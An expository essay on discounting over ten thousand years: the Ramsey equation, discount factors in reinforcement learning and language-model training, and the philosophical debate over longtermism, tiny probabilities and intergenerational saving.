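# Planning over ten thousand years and more: discount rates, patience and the objectives of AI systems

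## What discounting is and what it does over ten thousand years

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. A government discounts when it compares the cost of a flood barrier today with the damage the barrier would prevent in sixty years, and economists have argued for about a century over how steeply governments should discount. Engineers who train AI systems with rewards also discount, by including a number in the training objective that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

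Over a few decades, that number is one consideration among several, alongside the cost of the barrier and the likelihood of the flood. Over ten thousand years, it tends to outweigh the others. Few human plans reach that far (the burial of nuclear waste is the usual example), but the designer of a long-term planning agent, meaning an AI system that chooses actions for their effects over a long horizon, could in principle give it an objective with any horizon. The number also matters to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now, because discounting welfare at even one percent a year gives almost no weight to anything ten thousand years away.

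### Factors, rates and horizons

Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys the economists' debate and begins from a trade. Society can give up k units of consumption now and receive one unit t years later. (Consumption here stands for everything people use and enjoy, from rice to clean air, rolled into a single number.) The highest k worth paying is the discount factor for that delay. If the factor for fifty years is 0.6, one unit in fifty years is worth 0.6 of a unit today. The discount rate is the yearly percentage at which this weight falls, and when the rate r stays constant the factor after t years is

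R(t) = e^(−rt),

where e is about 2.718. This is exponential discounting: the weight falls by the same percentage each year. The best-known alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls quickly at first and ever more slowly with delay.

A planner with a low discount rate is patient. Patience is different from the time horizon, which is how far ahead outcomes count in the planner's objective. A contractor who cares equally about every day until the contract ends, and not at all about the days after, is perfectly patient but has a short horizon.

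### Why a later outcome might count for less

People can arrive at a positive discount rate for four different reasons, and adding these together without distinguishing them causes much confusion.

The simplest reason given for discounting is that welfare matters less merely because it comes later. On this view, curing a headache in 2126 is worth less than curing one in 2026, even if the sufferer, the pain and everything else are the same. Economists call the rate at which welfare itself loses weight over time the rate of pure time preference, and write it as δ. Economists and philosophers still disagree about whether δ should be zero.

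Growth gives a different reason to discount. If people in a century are several times richer, an extra thousand dollars will do less for them than it would for people now, just as it does less for a millionaire than for a nurse. Their welfare counts as much as ours, but the money adds less to it. How much less depends on the growth rate of consumption, g, and on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists write as η. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if η = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years.

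An outcome may also never happen because the future being planned for ends first, for example through extinction. If the yearly probability of that, the hazard rate, is a constant h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), which has the same form as a discount factor. Expected welfare therefore shrinks at the rate h even for a planner who is impartial between dates. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change used a figure of 0.1% a year, which tables of discount rates usually list under δ, though Greaves points out that it represents this kind of risk. At that rate, the chance of survival is 90% over a century but about one in 22,000 over ten thousand years, and probably few people who use the figure for climate policy mean to claim that.

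Finally, money could earn a return in the meantime. Suppose a project costs 50 now and delivers 100 in twenty years, while an ordinary investment at 5% would turn the same 50 into 136. The project loses, even if the later year matters just as much. Greaves resolves the apparent clash between this test and the welfare-based one by asking what the project competes with. If the alternative is to spend the 50 now, the project may still be well worth doing. If the alternative is to invest the money elsewhere, the project has to beat the return available there. In a society that already saved exactly the right amount, the two tests would give the same rate. This argument is weak over ten thousand years, because it needs an investment that somebody can rely on for the whole period, and one unit compounding at 1% would have to become about 3×10⁴³ units.

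### The value function and the Ramsey equation

To combine these considerations, economists write down a value function: a formula that assigns a number to each possible course of history, higher for better. Most of the discounting literature uses

V = ∫ Δ(t) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt.

For each moment t, the formula converts average consumption per person, c(t), into welfare using the function u, then multiplies it by the number of people alive, N(t), and by the weight given to welfare at that moment, Δ(t). The integral adds up the results over all moments. Welfare counts the same whenever it occurs if Δ(t) is always 1. If Δ(t) falls over time, δ is the rate at which it falls. The formula leaves out inequality among people alive at the same time by giving everyone the average, a simplification Greaves calls far from innocuous. It also takes population size as given.

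The Ramsey equation, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's work of 1928, follows from this formula. Add one unit of consumption at time t and share it among the N(t) people alive. Each gets 1/N(t) of a unit, and each person's welfare rises by u′(c(t))/N(t), where u′ is the welfare gained per extra unit of consumption. There are N(t) such people, so the population cancels out and V rises by Δ(t) × u′(c(t)). The discount factor for consumption is this gain divided by the gain from one extra unit today:

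R(t) = Δ(t) u′(c(t)) / [Δ(0) u′(c(0))].

How fast does R(t) fall? A product falls at the sum of the rates at which its parts fall. The weight Δ falls at the rate δ. The other part, u′, falls because people are getting richer: consumption grows at the rate g, and each one percent of growth lowers u′ by η percent (formally, η = −c u″/u′, where u″ is the rate at which u′ itself changes as consumption rises). So u′ falls at the rate ηg, and

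r = δ + ηg.

A planner who also counts the hazard rate adds it to δ, since both act on the weight Δ(t).

The equation holds for small changes to a given path of history. A project big enough to alter the path itself, as many schemes for the very long run would be, changes c(t) and therefore the discount rate. The planner must then compare V for the two histories directly.

*Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's preprint of the same survey, lists the inputs that various authors chose. Stern took δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. In 2008 William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, took δ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, which gives 5%. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much climate action is worth its cost almost entirely to the gap between those two rates. Impartiality between dates does not by itself produce a low discount rate on goods.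 A French government report of 2005 set δ at zero for the first thirty years and still arrived at a rate of 4% for that period, all of it from growth.

We also can't assume that the growth term stays constant. Growth of 2% a year for ten thousand years would multiply consumption by nearly 10⁸⁷, and physical limits would presumably stop it long before then.

### The arithmetic at ten thousand years

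Discount rates of 1.4% and 5% give weights of about 0.25 and 0.007 to effects 100 years from now. These weights differ greatly, but a policy analyst can still use either one. The weights behave differently further into the future.

| Discount rate per year | Weight after 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.007 | 2×10⁻²² | 7×10⁻²¹⁸ |
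| 1.4% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 8×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁶¹ |
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.37 | 4.5×10⁻⁵ | 4×10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 4.5×10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01% | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

If the 1% applies to welfare, the lives of eight billion people ten thousand years from now together count for about 3×10⁻³⁴ of one life today. Lowering the rate for distant years, as some governments do, makes little difference over ten thousand years. Greaves reports that the 2003 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, recommended 1% for consumption more than 200 years away. That still gives the year 10,000 a weight below 3×10⁻⁴³.

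A choice between two projects shows how discounting affects a plan. Project A yields one unit of welfare a year for the next fifty years. Project B yields nothing for ten thousand years and then one unit a year forever. Both yields are in welfare, so growth doesn't affect the comparison, and r here is δ plus the hazard rate. The discounted totals are (1 − e^(−50r))/r for A and e^(−10,000r)/r for B.

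| Discount rate per year | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39 | 4×10⁻⁴² |
| 0.1% | 49 | 0.05 |
| 0.05% | 49 | 13 |
| 0.03% | 50 | 166 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 3,679 |

B is better than A only below the break-even rate of roughly 0.04% a year, and its advantage quickly becomes enormous as the rate falls. At a rate of exactly zero, B has infinite value, which creates other problems. A's value hardly changes across most of the table.

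The size of B's benefit matters much less than the discount rate. If B were ten times better, yielding ten units a year, the break-even rate would rise only from about 0.04% to just under 0.06%. Even if B were a million times better, the break-even rate would be only about 0.16%. At 1% a year, B would have to be some 10⁴³ times better to match A. A planner could therefore keep improving estimates of what B would achieve without ever changing the choice between A and B, even when revising the rate by a few hundredths of a percentage point would reverse it.

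Planning over decades is much less sensitive to the discount rate. If B's benefits began in year 50 instead of year 10,000, B would beat A at any rate below about 1.4%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the rate would change the weight on year 50 by only 5%, but it changes the weight on year 10,000 by a factor of 22,000, because the error compounds every year. To get the weight right to within a factor of two, a planner needs to know the rate to within 1.4 percentage points at 50 years and to within 0.007 percentage points at 10,000 years. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate a yearly risk of extinction that precisely.

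### Discounting in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts step by step, by attaching numerical rewards to what happens and adjusting the program so that it collects more of them. The quantity to maximise is the return, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines in the usual way as the sum of later rewards, each multiplied by one more power of γ:

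G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor per time step, γ, is between 0 and 1. If each step lasted a year, γ would equal e^(−r). An agent is short-sighted if γ is near 0 and patient if γ is near 1.

One reason to use γ < 1 is mathematical convenience. If rewards are bounded, the return stays finite even when the task never ends, because the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it roughly measures how many steps ahead matter. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, though about 37% of the total weight lies beyond them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen share ε of the total weight. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, this is 459 steps.

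The hazard interpretation of discounting also applies to reinforcement learning. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a process that stops with probability 1−γ at every step, so γᵗ is the chance that it is still running after t steps. A γ of 0.99 can therefore represent either impatience or a 1% chance of stopping at each step, and the agent's best behaviour is the same in both cases. The chance of stopping can also vary from step to step. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) weights the reward at step h by the probability that the task lasts at least h steps, whatever the distribution of task lengths.

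As with projects A and B, changing γ can reverse a choice, sometimes more than once. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an example in which one branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is highest at γ = 0.5 and zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1. The agent takes this branch for middling values of γ and avoids it when γ is very low, because the gain is heavily discounted, or very high, because the loss nearly cancels the gain.

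Engineers have used horizons far shorter than ten thousand years. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Each of its steps lasted 0.133 seconds, and a γ of 0.9993 gave it a horizon of about 180 seconds of game time. When the researchers resumed training with longer horizons, the agent won more often, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizon they tried, six to twelve minutes. Ten thousand years is more than 400 million times as long as twelve minutes. At one step a second, it is about 3×10¹¹ steps, so a horizon that long requires 1−γ of about 3×10⁻¹². In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, such a γ rounds to exactly 1.

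Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all frameworks for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, set γ to exactly 1. The reasons are practical. Each response ends, so the return is finite without discounting, and the model typically receives a single reward at the end. With γ < 1, that reward would shrink as the response grew longer, which would push the model towards brevity.

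Experiments with models that act over several turns support this, and show that the push can help or harm. *GEM* (2025) trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". Lower values of γ pushed it towards halving the range each time, the strategy that needs the fewest turns. On longer tasks, *ProCredit* (2026) found that discounting lowered performance, mostly on medium and hard problems, where the model had learned to skip steps that the solution required. One of the paper's comparison methods used γ = 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of twenty turns.

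Like the contractor, a training objective with γ = 1 gives equal weight to everything up to the end of the episode and no weight to anything afterwards, so the objective alone does not make a model plan over millennia.

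## The case for counting all times equally

A designer who wants an objective to cover ten thousand years has to decide how much weight to give welfare at each date. The simplest answer is to give it the same weight at every date, so δ = 0. Growth and the hazard rate can still lower the weight of later outcomes, but the date alone makes no difference.

Many economists and philosophers hold that all times should count equally. Greaves names Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Arthur Pigou among the older writers who took this as an axiom, and John Broome among the living ones. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports that moral philosophers broadly agree, but suspects they have neglected reasons that depend on who is acting, such as a parent's reasons to favour their own child.

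### Persons, places and dates

The basic argument appeals to impartiality. If only the year of the headache from the previous section changed, and the sufferer's psychology, her circumstances and what she deserves stayed the same, everything that seemed to make the cure worthwhile would still be true. Its value should therefore be the same. Greaves fairly puts the word "argument" in quotation marks, because someone who insists that the year matters has made no logical mistake, and the appeal persuades only people who share the judgement that it doesn't.

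An analogy with space makes the judgement easier to accept. A Canadian donor who can prevent either two cases of malaria in Zambia or one in Honduras, at the same cost, should choose Zambia, even though it is farther away. Derek Parfit described a parallel case for time in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which we can prevent, with certainty and for the same money, either a minor catastrophe in 100 years or a much greater one in 200 years. With δ at 3%, the later catastrophe has to be 20 times as bad before preventing it becomes the better choice. Almost everyone affected by either catastrophe is a stranger who isn't born yet, so even a person who gives extra weight to her own generation has no reason to prefer year 100 to year 200.

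Greaves reports a further argument, from the economist Tyler Cowen, that assumes less than full impartiality. It uses the Pareto principle, on which a state of affairs is better overall if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and everyone else would fare the same either way. By the Pareto principle, the later life is better. But if δ is 1%, moving Sarah's life a century later cuts its weight to 0.37, and her welfare would have to be 2.7 times as high to make up for that. So with a positive δ, a change can count as bad even though it benefits the only person it affects. Real people can't choose their century, but the example shows that anyone who keeps a positive δ has to give up the Pareto principle for cases like Sarah's.

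### Things that merely go along with time

Parfit argues in Appendix F of the same book that so many people find discounting natural because they use time as a proxy for other things. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A philosopher’s guide to discounting*, cites that appendix for the point that economists write the weights as a function of time, while the reasons behind the weights may concern things only correlated with time. For instance, later effects are often less certain, and later people are often richer.

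Discounting for time gives the wrong answer when the correlation fails. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, asks about grave harms to our successors, such as accidental deaths from escaped radiation. One example would be a leak from a store of nuclear waste whose steel canisters will probably last about a thousand years. If the chance of a leak is one in a million each year until then and one in a thousand each year afterwards, a leak in year 1,100 is a thousand times more likely than a leak today. But a planner who discounts at 1% a year "for uncertainty" gives the later leak about one 60,000th of the weight. Economic growth doesn't justify the discount either, since a person killed by radiation loses just as much if her neighbours are rich. Nor does the return on investment, because a fund that has grown for a thousand years can pay for a clean-up but can't compensate the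 dead.

The planner can instead count each of these things directly. It multiplies each harm by its probability, adjusts benefits in money for the wealth of the people who receive them, and compares the project with investments that are actually available. After that, the only reason left to discount a harm or benefit further would be that it comes later.

This argument removes the usual support for a positive δ, but it doesn't refute someone who sincerely prefers earlier welfare for its own sake. Refuting that person requires the appeal to impartiality or one of the stranger consequences below. A defender of discounting could also say that a single rate is a handy approximation. That may be true over thirty years, but over ten thousand years the approximation can be wrong by a factor of 10⁴⁰.

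### One life against a million

With any constant positive δ, one life today outweighs any number of lives far enough in the future. It outweighs X lives that are more than ln(X)/δ years away, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| δ per year | Years until one life now outweighs 1,000 lives | A million lives | Eight billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 230 | 461 | 760 |
| 1% | 691 | 1,382 | 2,280 |
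| 0.1% | 6,908 | 13,816 | 22,800 |
| 0.01% | 69,078 | 138,155 | 228,000 |

Lowering δ postpones the result but never removes it. In "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992), Cowen and Parfit make the point by looking back from the present, with the example of a person who learns on their twenty-first birthday that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted more dessert one evening. Cleopatra lived about 2,050 years ago, so at a discount rate of 1% a year, this person's death would have had roughly a billionth of the weight of a death in her own time.

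Governments sometimes act as if they accept this reasoning. Kenneth Arrow, an economist who defended a positive δ, observed that rules requiring the chance of rupture at a nuclear waste site to be very small over ten thousand years imply almost no discounting.

The exchange rates are an argument against a constant δ, or any δ that stays above some positive floor, but a weaker one against a δ that declines towards zero. Under the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+kd) with k = 0.01, one life now equals 101 lives in ten thousand years, and the rate reaches a million only after a hundred million years. A flat reduction for everyone not yet born would keep their exchange rate fixed, however far in the future they live. So someone could accept everything in the table and still give the future less than full weight.

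Discounting also creates a problem about the past. If δ applies backwards as well as forwards, then at 1% a death in the year 1026 was 22,000 times worse than a death in 2026, which nobody believes. If δ applies only forwards from the present, the planner's judgements change as time passes. Greaves illustrates this with Ben, who cuts the weight of his own future enjoyment by 60% for each day of delay but counts the past and present equally. On Monday, he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday (weight 0.4) to two on Wednesday (2 × 0.16 = 0.32). By Wednesday, he counts both days the same and wishes he had waited for the two, as he could have predicted on Monday. Greaves regards this as a fairly mild fault, since Ben never tries to reverse his decision while he still can. It would hardly matter to a planner that did not care about evaluating its past.

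### What changes for a planner with a long horizon

With δ at zero, the choice between project A, with its fifty years of benefits, and project B, whose endless benefits start in ten thousand years, depends only on the hazard rate. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) cites an estimate that humanity could expect to last at least 87,000 years if natural causes were the only threat. This corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.001% a year, at which B is worth about 78,000 units and A about 50. At Stern's 0.1%, A is worth far more than B. The choice therefore depends on how much people add to the natural risk.

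A planner might be able to change the hazard rate, unlike δ. If each year of survival is worth one unit and the hazard rate is constant at h, the expected value of the whole future is 1/h. Cutting h from 0.1% to 0.05% doubles that value from 1,000 units to 2,000, as would doubling the welfare of every future year. For a planner who counts all times equally, survival therefore matters more than nearly any improvement to a particular century.

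In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the size of the possible future to argue for the same priority. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to hold about 10¹³ stars. If each star could sustain 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If an advanced civilisation instead used the stars to power computers, each could supply perhaps 10⁴² operations per second. He estimates that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, so there would be room for about 10³⁸ simulated minds. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster would then forgo about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ per second. With biological people only, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives per second.

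Bostrom concludes from these numbers that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Suppose settlement would produce value at a steady rate for T years. A delay of d years loses d years' worth of value, while an increase of p in the probability of never settling loses p × T years' worth. The losses are equal when d = pT. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if T is one billion, a single percentage point of risk loses as much as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years", whereas we could realistically speed things up or slow them down by only years or decades. In biological lives, a year's delay loses about 10²¹ and a percentage point of risk about 10²⁸.

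Bostrom notes that the waste would remain enormous under some discounting, but the priority of safety over speed is more sensitive to it. If the value of a settled future shrinks at a rate r a year, because of δ or because the settled civilisation might itself die out, a delay of d years loses a fraction of about rd of the total. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of only about 0.01/r years, which is a century at 0.01%, ten years at 0.1%, and one year at 1%. For it to justify Bostrom's ten million years, r has to be about one in a billion per year. His ratio therefore requires a δ of almost exactly zero and a civilisation that becomes almost perfectly safe once it has spread.

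It also requires that creating additional happy people is good, which does not follow from counting all times equally. Bostrom considers the view that we owe concern only to people who exist now or will come to exist anyway. On this view, if none of them would live to see settlement, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He considers that a terrible loss, but in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, speed also matters a great deal, because more of them would die of old age during a delay.

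### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill want a conclusion that applies to more people than utilitarians who hope to settle space. They defend strong longtermism, roughly the thesis that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. They define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now. They take the most important decisions people face today to be how a society or an individual spends money when any cause is open to them, and which career a person chooses. In these decisions, they claim, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and its benefits are much larger after that date than before it.

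The argument compares the most good that money can do in each period, and it runs as follows.

1. Welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, and the value of an option is its expected total welfare.
2. The expected number of future lives is vast.
3. Some ways of spending money improve the prospects of those lives by more than a negligible amount.
4. The good that the same money can do in the next hundred years is limited.
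5. So the best available far-future benefits are many times larger than the best near-future ones.

For the fourth step, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They admit that something more speculative might do better, but argue that even a large upward correction would make little difference. For the second step, they use Newberry's 2021 estimates of the number of future lives in several scenarios. These estimates are enormous, and the table below lists them. The last column divides 0.025 by each estimate to give the reduction in the probability of extinction that $100 would have to achieve to match bednets.

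| Scenario | Future lives | Reduction in extinction risk per $100 that matches bednets |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for about a million years | 10¹⁴ | 2.5×10⁻¹⁶ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10¹⁸ | 2.5×10⁻²⁰ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 2.5×10⁻²⁹ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 2.5×10⁻³⁸ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10⁴⁵ | 2.5×10⁻⁴⁷ |

The argument doesn't depend on people settling space. In the most modest scenario, spending $1 billion has to lower the risk of extinction by only about one in 400 million for the argument to hold. But the scenarios with larger populations dominate any average. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 0.01% credence in people filling the Milky Way adds 10³² to the expected number of lives.

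Greaves and MacAskill describe most of the assumptions in the first step as dispensable, and argue that the conclusion survives risk aversion, extra concern for the worse off and several views about the value of creating people. The conclusion is much more sensitive to a constant positive δ. At δ = 1%, a galaxy-wide civilisation that begins in ten thousand years and supports 10²³ new lives a year has a total present weight of less than a billionth of a billionth of one life. The third step raises the separate question of whether anyone can foresee such distant effects. The routes they propose are preventing early extinction and influencing which lasting state civilisation settles into, since bad values or institutions, once locked in, could persist as long as civilisation does.

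Even if every step holds, it is unclear how much of ordinary life should change. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that there is a gap between the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments support and a more expansive form. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. Showing that the next billion dollars should go to the far future is much easier than showing that most of a society's money should.

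### Tiny chances of vast futures

Greaves and MacAskill say that one of their controversial assumptions, about how to treat very small probabilities, may be essential. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper illustrates the worry with a hypothetical choice between two ways to spend $1 billion. The money would save about 250,000 people if spent on bednets. It could instead reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, which would save a billion lives in expectation in the most modest scenario but achieve nothing in 99,999 cases out of 100,000.

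Some people will accept that, but the same reasoning leads to conclusions that are much harder to accept. If a project has one chance in 10³⁰ of securing a future in which digital minds settle the Milky Way, its expected value is 10¹⁵ lives. A planner that maximises expected welfare must choose it over a project that is certain to save all eight billion people alive today. Nobody could tell whether the true chance was one in 10³⁰ or one in 10⁵⁰, so the planner would choose whichever speculative project had the largest supposed payoff.

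One reply is that people already act on probabilities like those in the practical case. The Dutch built the sea defences of central Holland to a standard of one flood in ten thousand years, and few people call that fanatical. A society that spends billions on reducing extinction risk may be acting on similar chances. The chance is far smaller for a single donor, because $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion and its share of the effect is one in a trillion. But it would be odd if ten million people were right to fund the project together and each of them was wrong to contribute. I find this reply fairly convincing for large and well-understood risks. It doesn't help with the galaxy case, where the planner really is acting on one chance in 10³⁰.

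Bounded value deals with the galaxy case by putting a ceiling on the total good that an act can do, while still counting welfare the same at every date. For example, the value of saving N lives might be B(1 − e^(−N/B)), which is almost exactly N when N is small and never exceeds B. If B is 10¹² lives, one chance in 10³⁰ of any future, however large, is worth at most 10⁻¹⁸ of a life, and the planner can ignore it. The $1 billion project is still worth about ten million lives, which is more than bednets would save. Bednets would do better only if B were below 25 billion, about three times the number of people now alive.

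The ceiling conflicts with a premise of Bostrom's argument, that one person's welfare does not count for less just because many other people are also happy. Near the ceiling, saving another billion people adds almost no value. If the ceiling applies to the total welfare of history, the value of saving a child today depends on how many people lived happily in the Bronze Age, which is hard to reconcile with the impartiality that motivated δ = 0. There is also no obvious way to choose B.

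Another reply is that morality can demand only so much. Perhaps people must give up some of their income for others, but not most of it, however much good the rest would do. The same limit is one answer to the complaint that δ = 0 would require the living to save far too much. But it only caps the budget and leaves open how to spend it. A donor who owes 5% of her income still has to choose between bednets and the long shot, and the long shot still comes out ahead because the numbers are so vast. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) even argue the reverse in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, that we are morally required to make the effort because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small.

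The remaining reply is to separate what is good from what one must do. As Greaves explains, someone can hold that future welfare is as valuable as present welfare without accepting a duty to maximise the total. Many ethical theories let people favour their own families to some degree, and many forbid certain acts even when they would produce the best outcome. A government that has promised its pensioners an income may not be free to spend the money on asteroid detection, however high the expected value of doing so.

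This keeps tiny chances from overriding promises and rights, but it has less force where neither is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill argue that any plausible ethical theory outside consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, also leads to a version of strong longtermism about what we ought to do. They reason that we ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are high enough, the sacrifice is small and the act breaks no serious prohibition. Many decisions about how to spend a spare billion dollars meet these conditions.

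An agent that only maximises the value function with δ = 0 has no prohibitions. It treats a broken promise as a harm to be weighed against benefits, and 10³⁶ possible lives will outweigh almost any harm. Its designer could make it behave better towards people alive today by raising δ, but an agent with a δ of 1% would also disregard a radiation leak in the year 5000 that killed a million people. Prohibitions written separately into the agent's objective would protect people alive today without making it disregard people in the future.

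## The case for giving nearer people more weight

Prohibitions can stop a planner from harming people alive today, but they don't limit how much it may ask those people to give up. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, accepts that a person's place in time seems morally irrelevant. He still tentatively concludes that δ should be about 1% a year, mainly because he thinks a δ of zero would oblige people to save far too much.

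### How much each generation would have to save

Arrow models an economy in which capital, K, is the only input to production. Each unit yields α units of output a year, so income is αK. People consume part of it and save the rest, which adds to the capital. Their welfare function has the same η at every level of consumption.

The optimal saving rate follows from the Ramsey equation. A unit saved earns α a year. On the best path, nobody can raise total value by moving a little consumption from one year to another, so α has to equal the discount rate on consumption: α = δ + ηg. Consumption therefore grows at g = (α − δ)/η. Capital has to grow at the same rate, which takes savings of gK a year out of an income of αK. The share of income saved is

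s = g/α = (α − δ)/(ηα).

If δ is zero, α cancels out and s = 1/η. Arrow takes η to be 1.5 or less, so every generation would have to save at least two thirds of its income. He calls this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Even Ramsey, who first derived the rule, admitted that it required much more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

A second case, which Arrow adapts from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, makes the demand look worse. Only people alive this year can make an investment, and each unit they give up yields a small amount every year from then on. With δ at zero and an endless future, giving anything less than their whole income is too little. Ten thousand years is long enough for a similar result. Suppose everyone has an income of 1 and each unit invested yields 0.001 a year, or 10 units in total. At η = 1.5, this year's people should keep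 giving until an extra unit is worth ten times as much to them as to later people, which happens once they have given up 78% of their income. Everyone afterwards is then better off by less than 0.1%. At a δ of 1%, the benefits from each unit invested are worth only 0.1 units, so this year's people should give nothing.

Arrow's remedy does less in the first case. The table shows the saving rate if capital returns 5% a year.

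| η | δ = 0 | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 27% | 13% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 10% |

At η = 1.5, a δ of 1% still leaves people saving more than half their income, though it would lower saving more if the return on capital were lower. Bringing saving down to 25% of income takes a δ of about 3.1%, which reduces the weight of welfare in ten thousand years to roughly 10⁻¹³⁶.

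Some economists prefer to raise η, since at η = 4 people save 25% without any pure time preference. But η also determines how much a transfer from rich to poor is worth today. Greaves describes a "leaky bucket" test, in which some money is lost as it passes from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000. The transfer is worthwhile at η = 1 if less than 60% is lost, and at η = 4 even if 97% is lost. Beard and Kaczmarek report in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that Stern and Taylor made a similar point against Nordhaus, asking whether he supported the huge transfers to today's poor that a high η would justify. Greaves cites estimates of η between 2 and 4 from the way people buy insurance, and between 1.3 and 2 from British tax policy. The corresponding saving rates range from a quarter to about three quarters.

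The figure of two thirds also depends on saving being the only source of growth. Greaves notes that assuming more technical progress lowers the optimal saving rate. Suppose, in a standard growth model, that technology raises output at a steady rate x and the owners of capital receive a third of national income. With δ at zero, the return on capital is ηx, so the capital stock is a third of income divided by ηx. Keeping that stock growing at x takes 1/(3η) of income, which is 22% at η = 1.5, a saving rate few people would call an incredible strain.

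The remaining case is an investment that only one generation can make. Here, a limit on how much people must sacrifice seems a better answer than a positive δ. It would protect this year's people from having to give up 78% of their income without lowering the weight of deaths in the year 5000. Greaves observes that people have a stronger complaint about sacrifice here than in the debate about giving to the poor, because those who benefit from our saving will probably be richer than we are. This is a good reason to set the limit low.

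### Ties between generations

Arrow also thinks people have moral obligations to themselves as well as to everyone else, so each generation may give its own welfare extra weight. This gives it no reason to weight one distant generation more than another. If the living count at 1, later people might all count at 0.5, whether they live in the year 2200 or 12,000. Arrow cites a 1994 survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney whose respondents gave benefits 100 years away only slightly more weight than benefits 200 years away.

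This produces a single drop in weight rather than a yearly decline. Arrow recovers something like a constant δ by also assuming that no generation controls the next. Each decides how much capital to pass on, knowing that its successors will favour themselves too. The resulting path of saving is roughly what some constant discount rate would produce, though nobody discounts that way. This holds only if generations can't bind their successors. In Arrow's economy, a planner in charge for the whole ten thousand years would have people alive now save less, and then save 1/η of income from then on.

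Family ties could make the weight fall with each generation. Most people think a parent may do more for her child than for a stranger, and perhaps somewhat less for a grandchild than for a child. Mogensen calls the extension of this idea to later generations "discounting for kinship". It doesn't imply that later people matter less in themselves, just as a man who cares most about his wife needn't think other people have a lower moral status.

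Parfit objected that special ties make no difference to whether we may inflict grave harms. Mogensen answers with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Diverting it may be permissible if that person is a stranger, but many people would think it wrong if it is your own child.

One family's loyalties are harder to turn into a discount rate for everyone. A Norwegian with no relatives in Bangladesh is no more related to Bangladeshis today than to those of 2150, so kinship gives her no reason to prefer development aid now to climate policy that helps Bangladeshis later. Mogensen's solution is to treat everyone now alive as a group. If two parents each have a child among three drowning people, and together can save exactly two, then as a pair they have most reason to save their own children, although neither has any special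 reason to care about the other's child. In the same way, all of us together may have more reason to care about the next generation, who are our children, than about later generations. Mogensen leaves open exactly how such a group comes to have reasons that its members lack.

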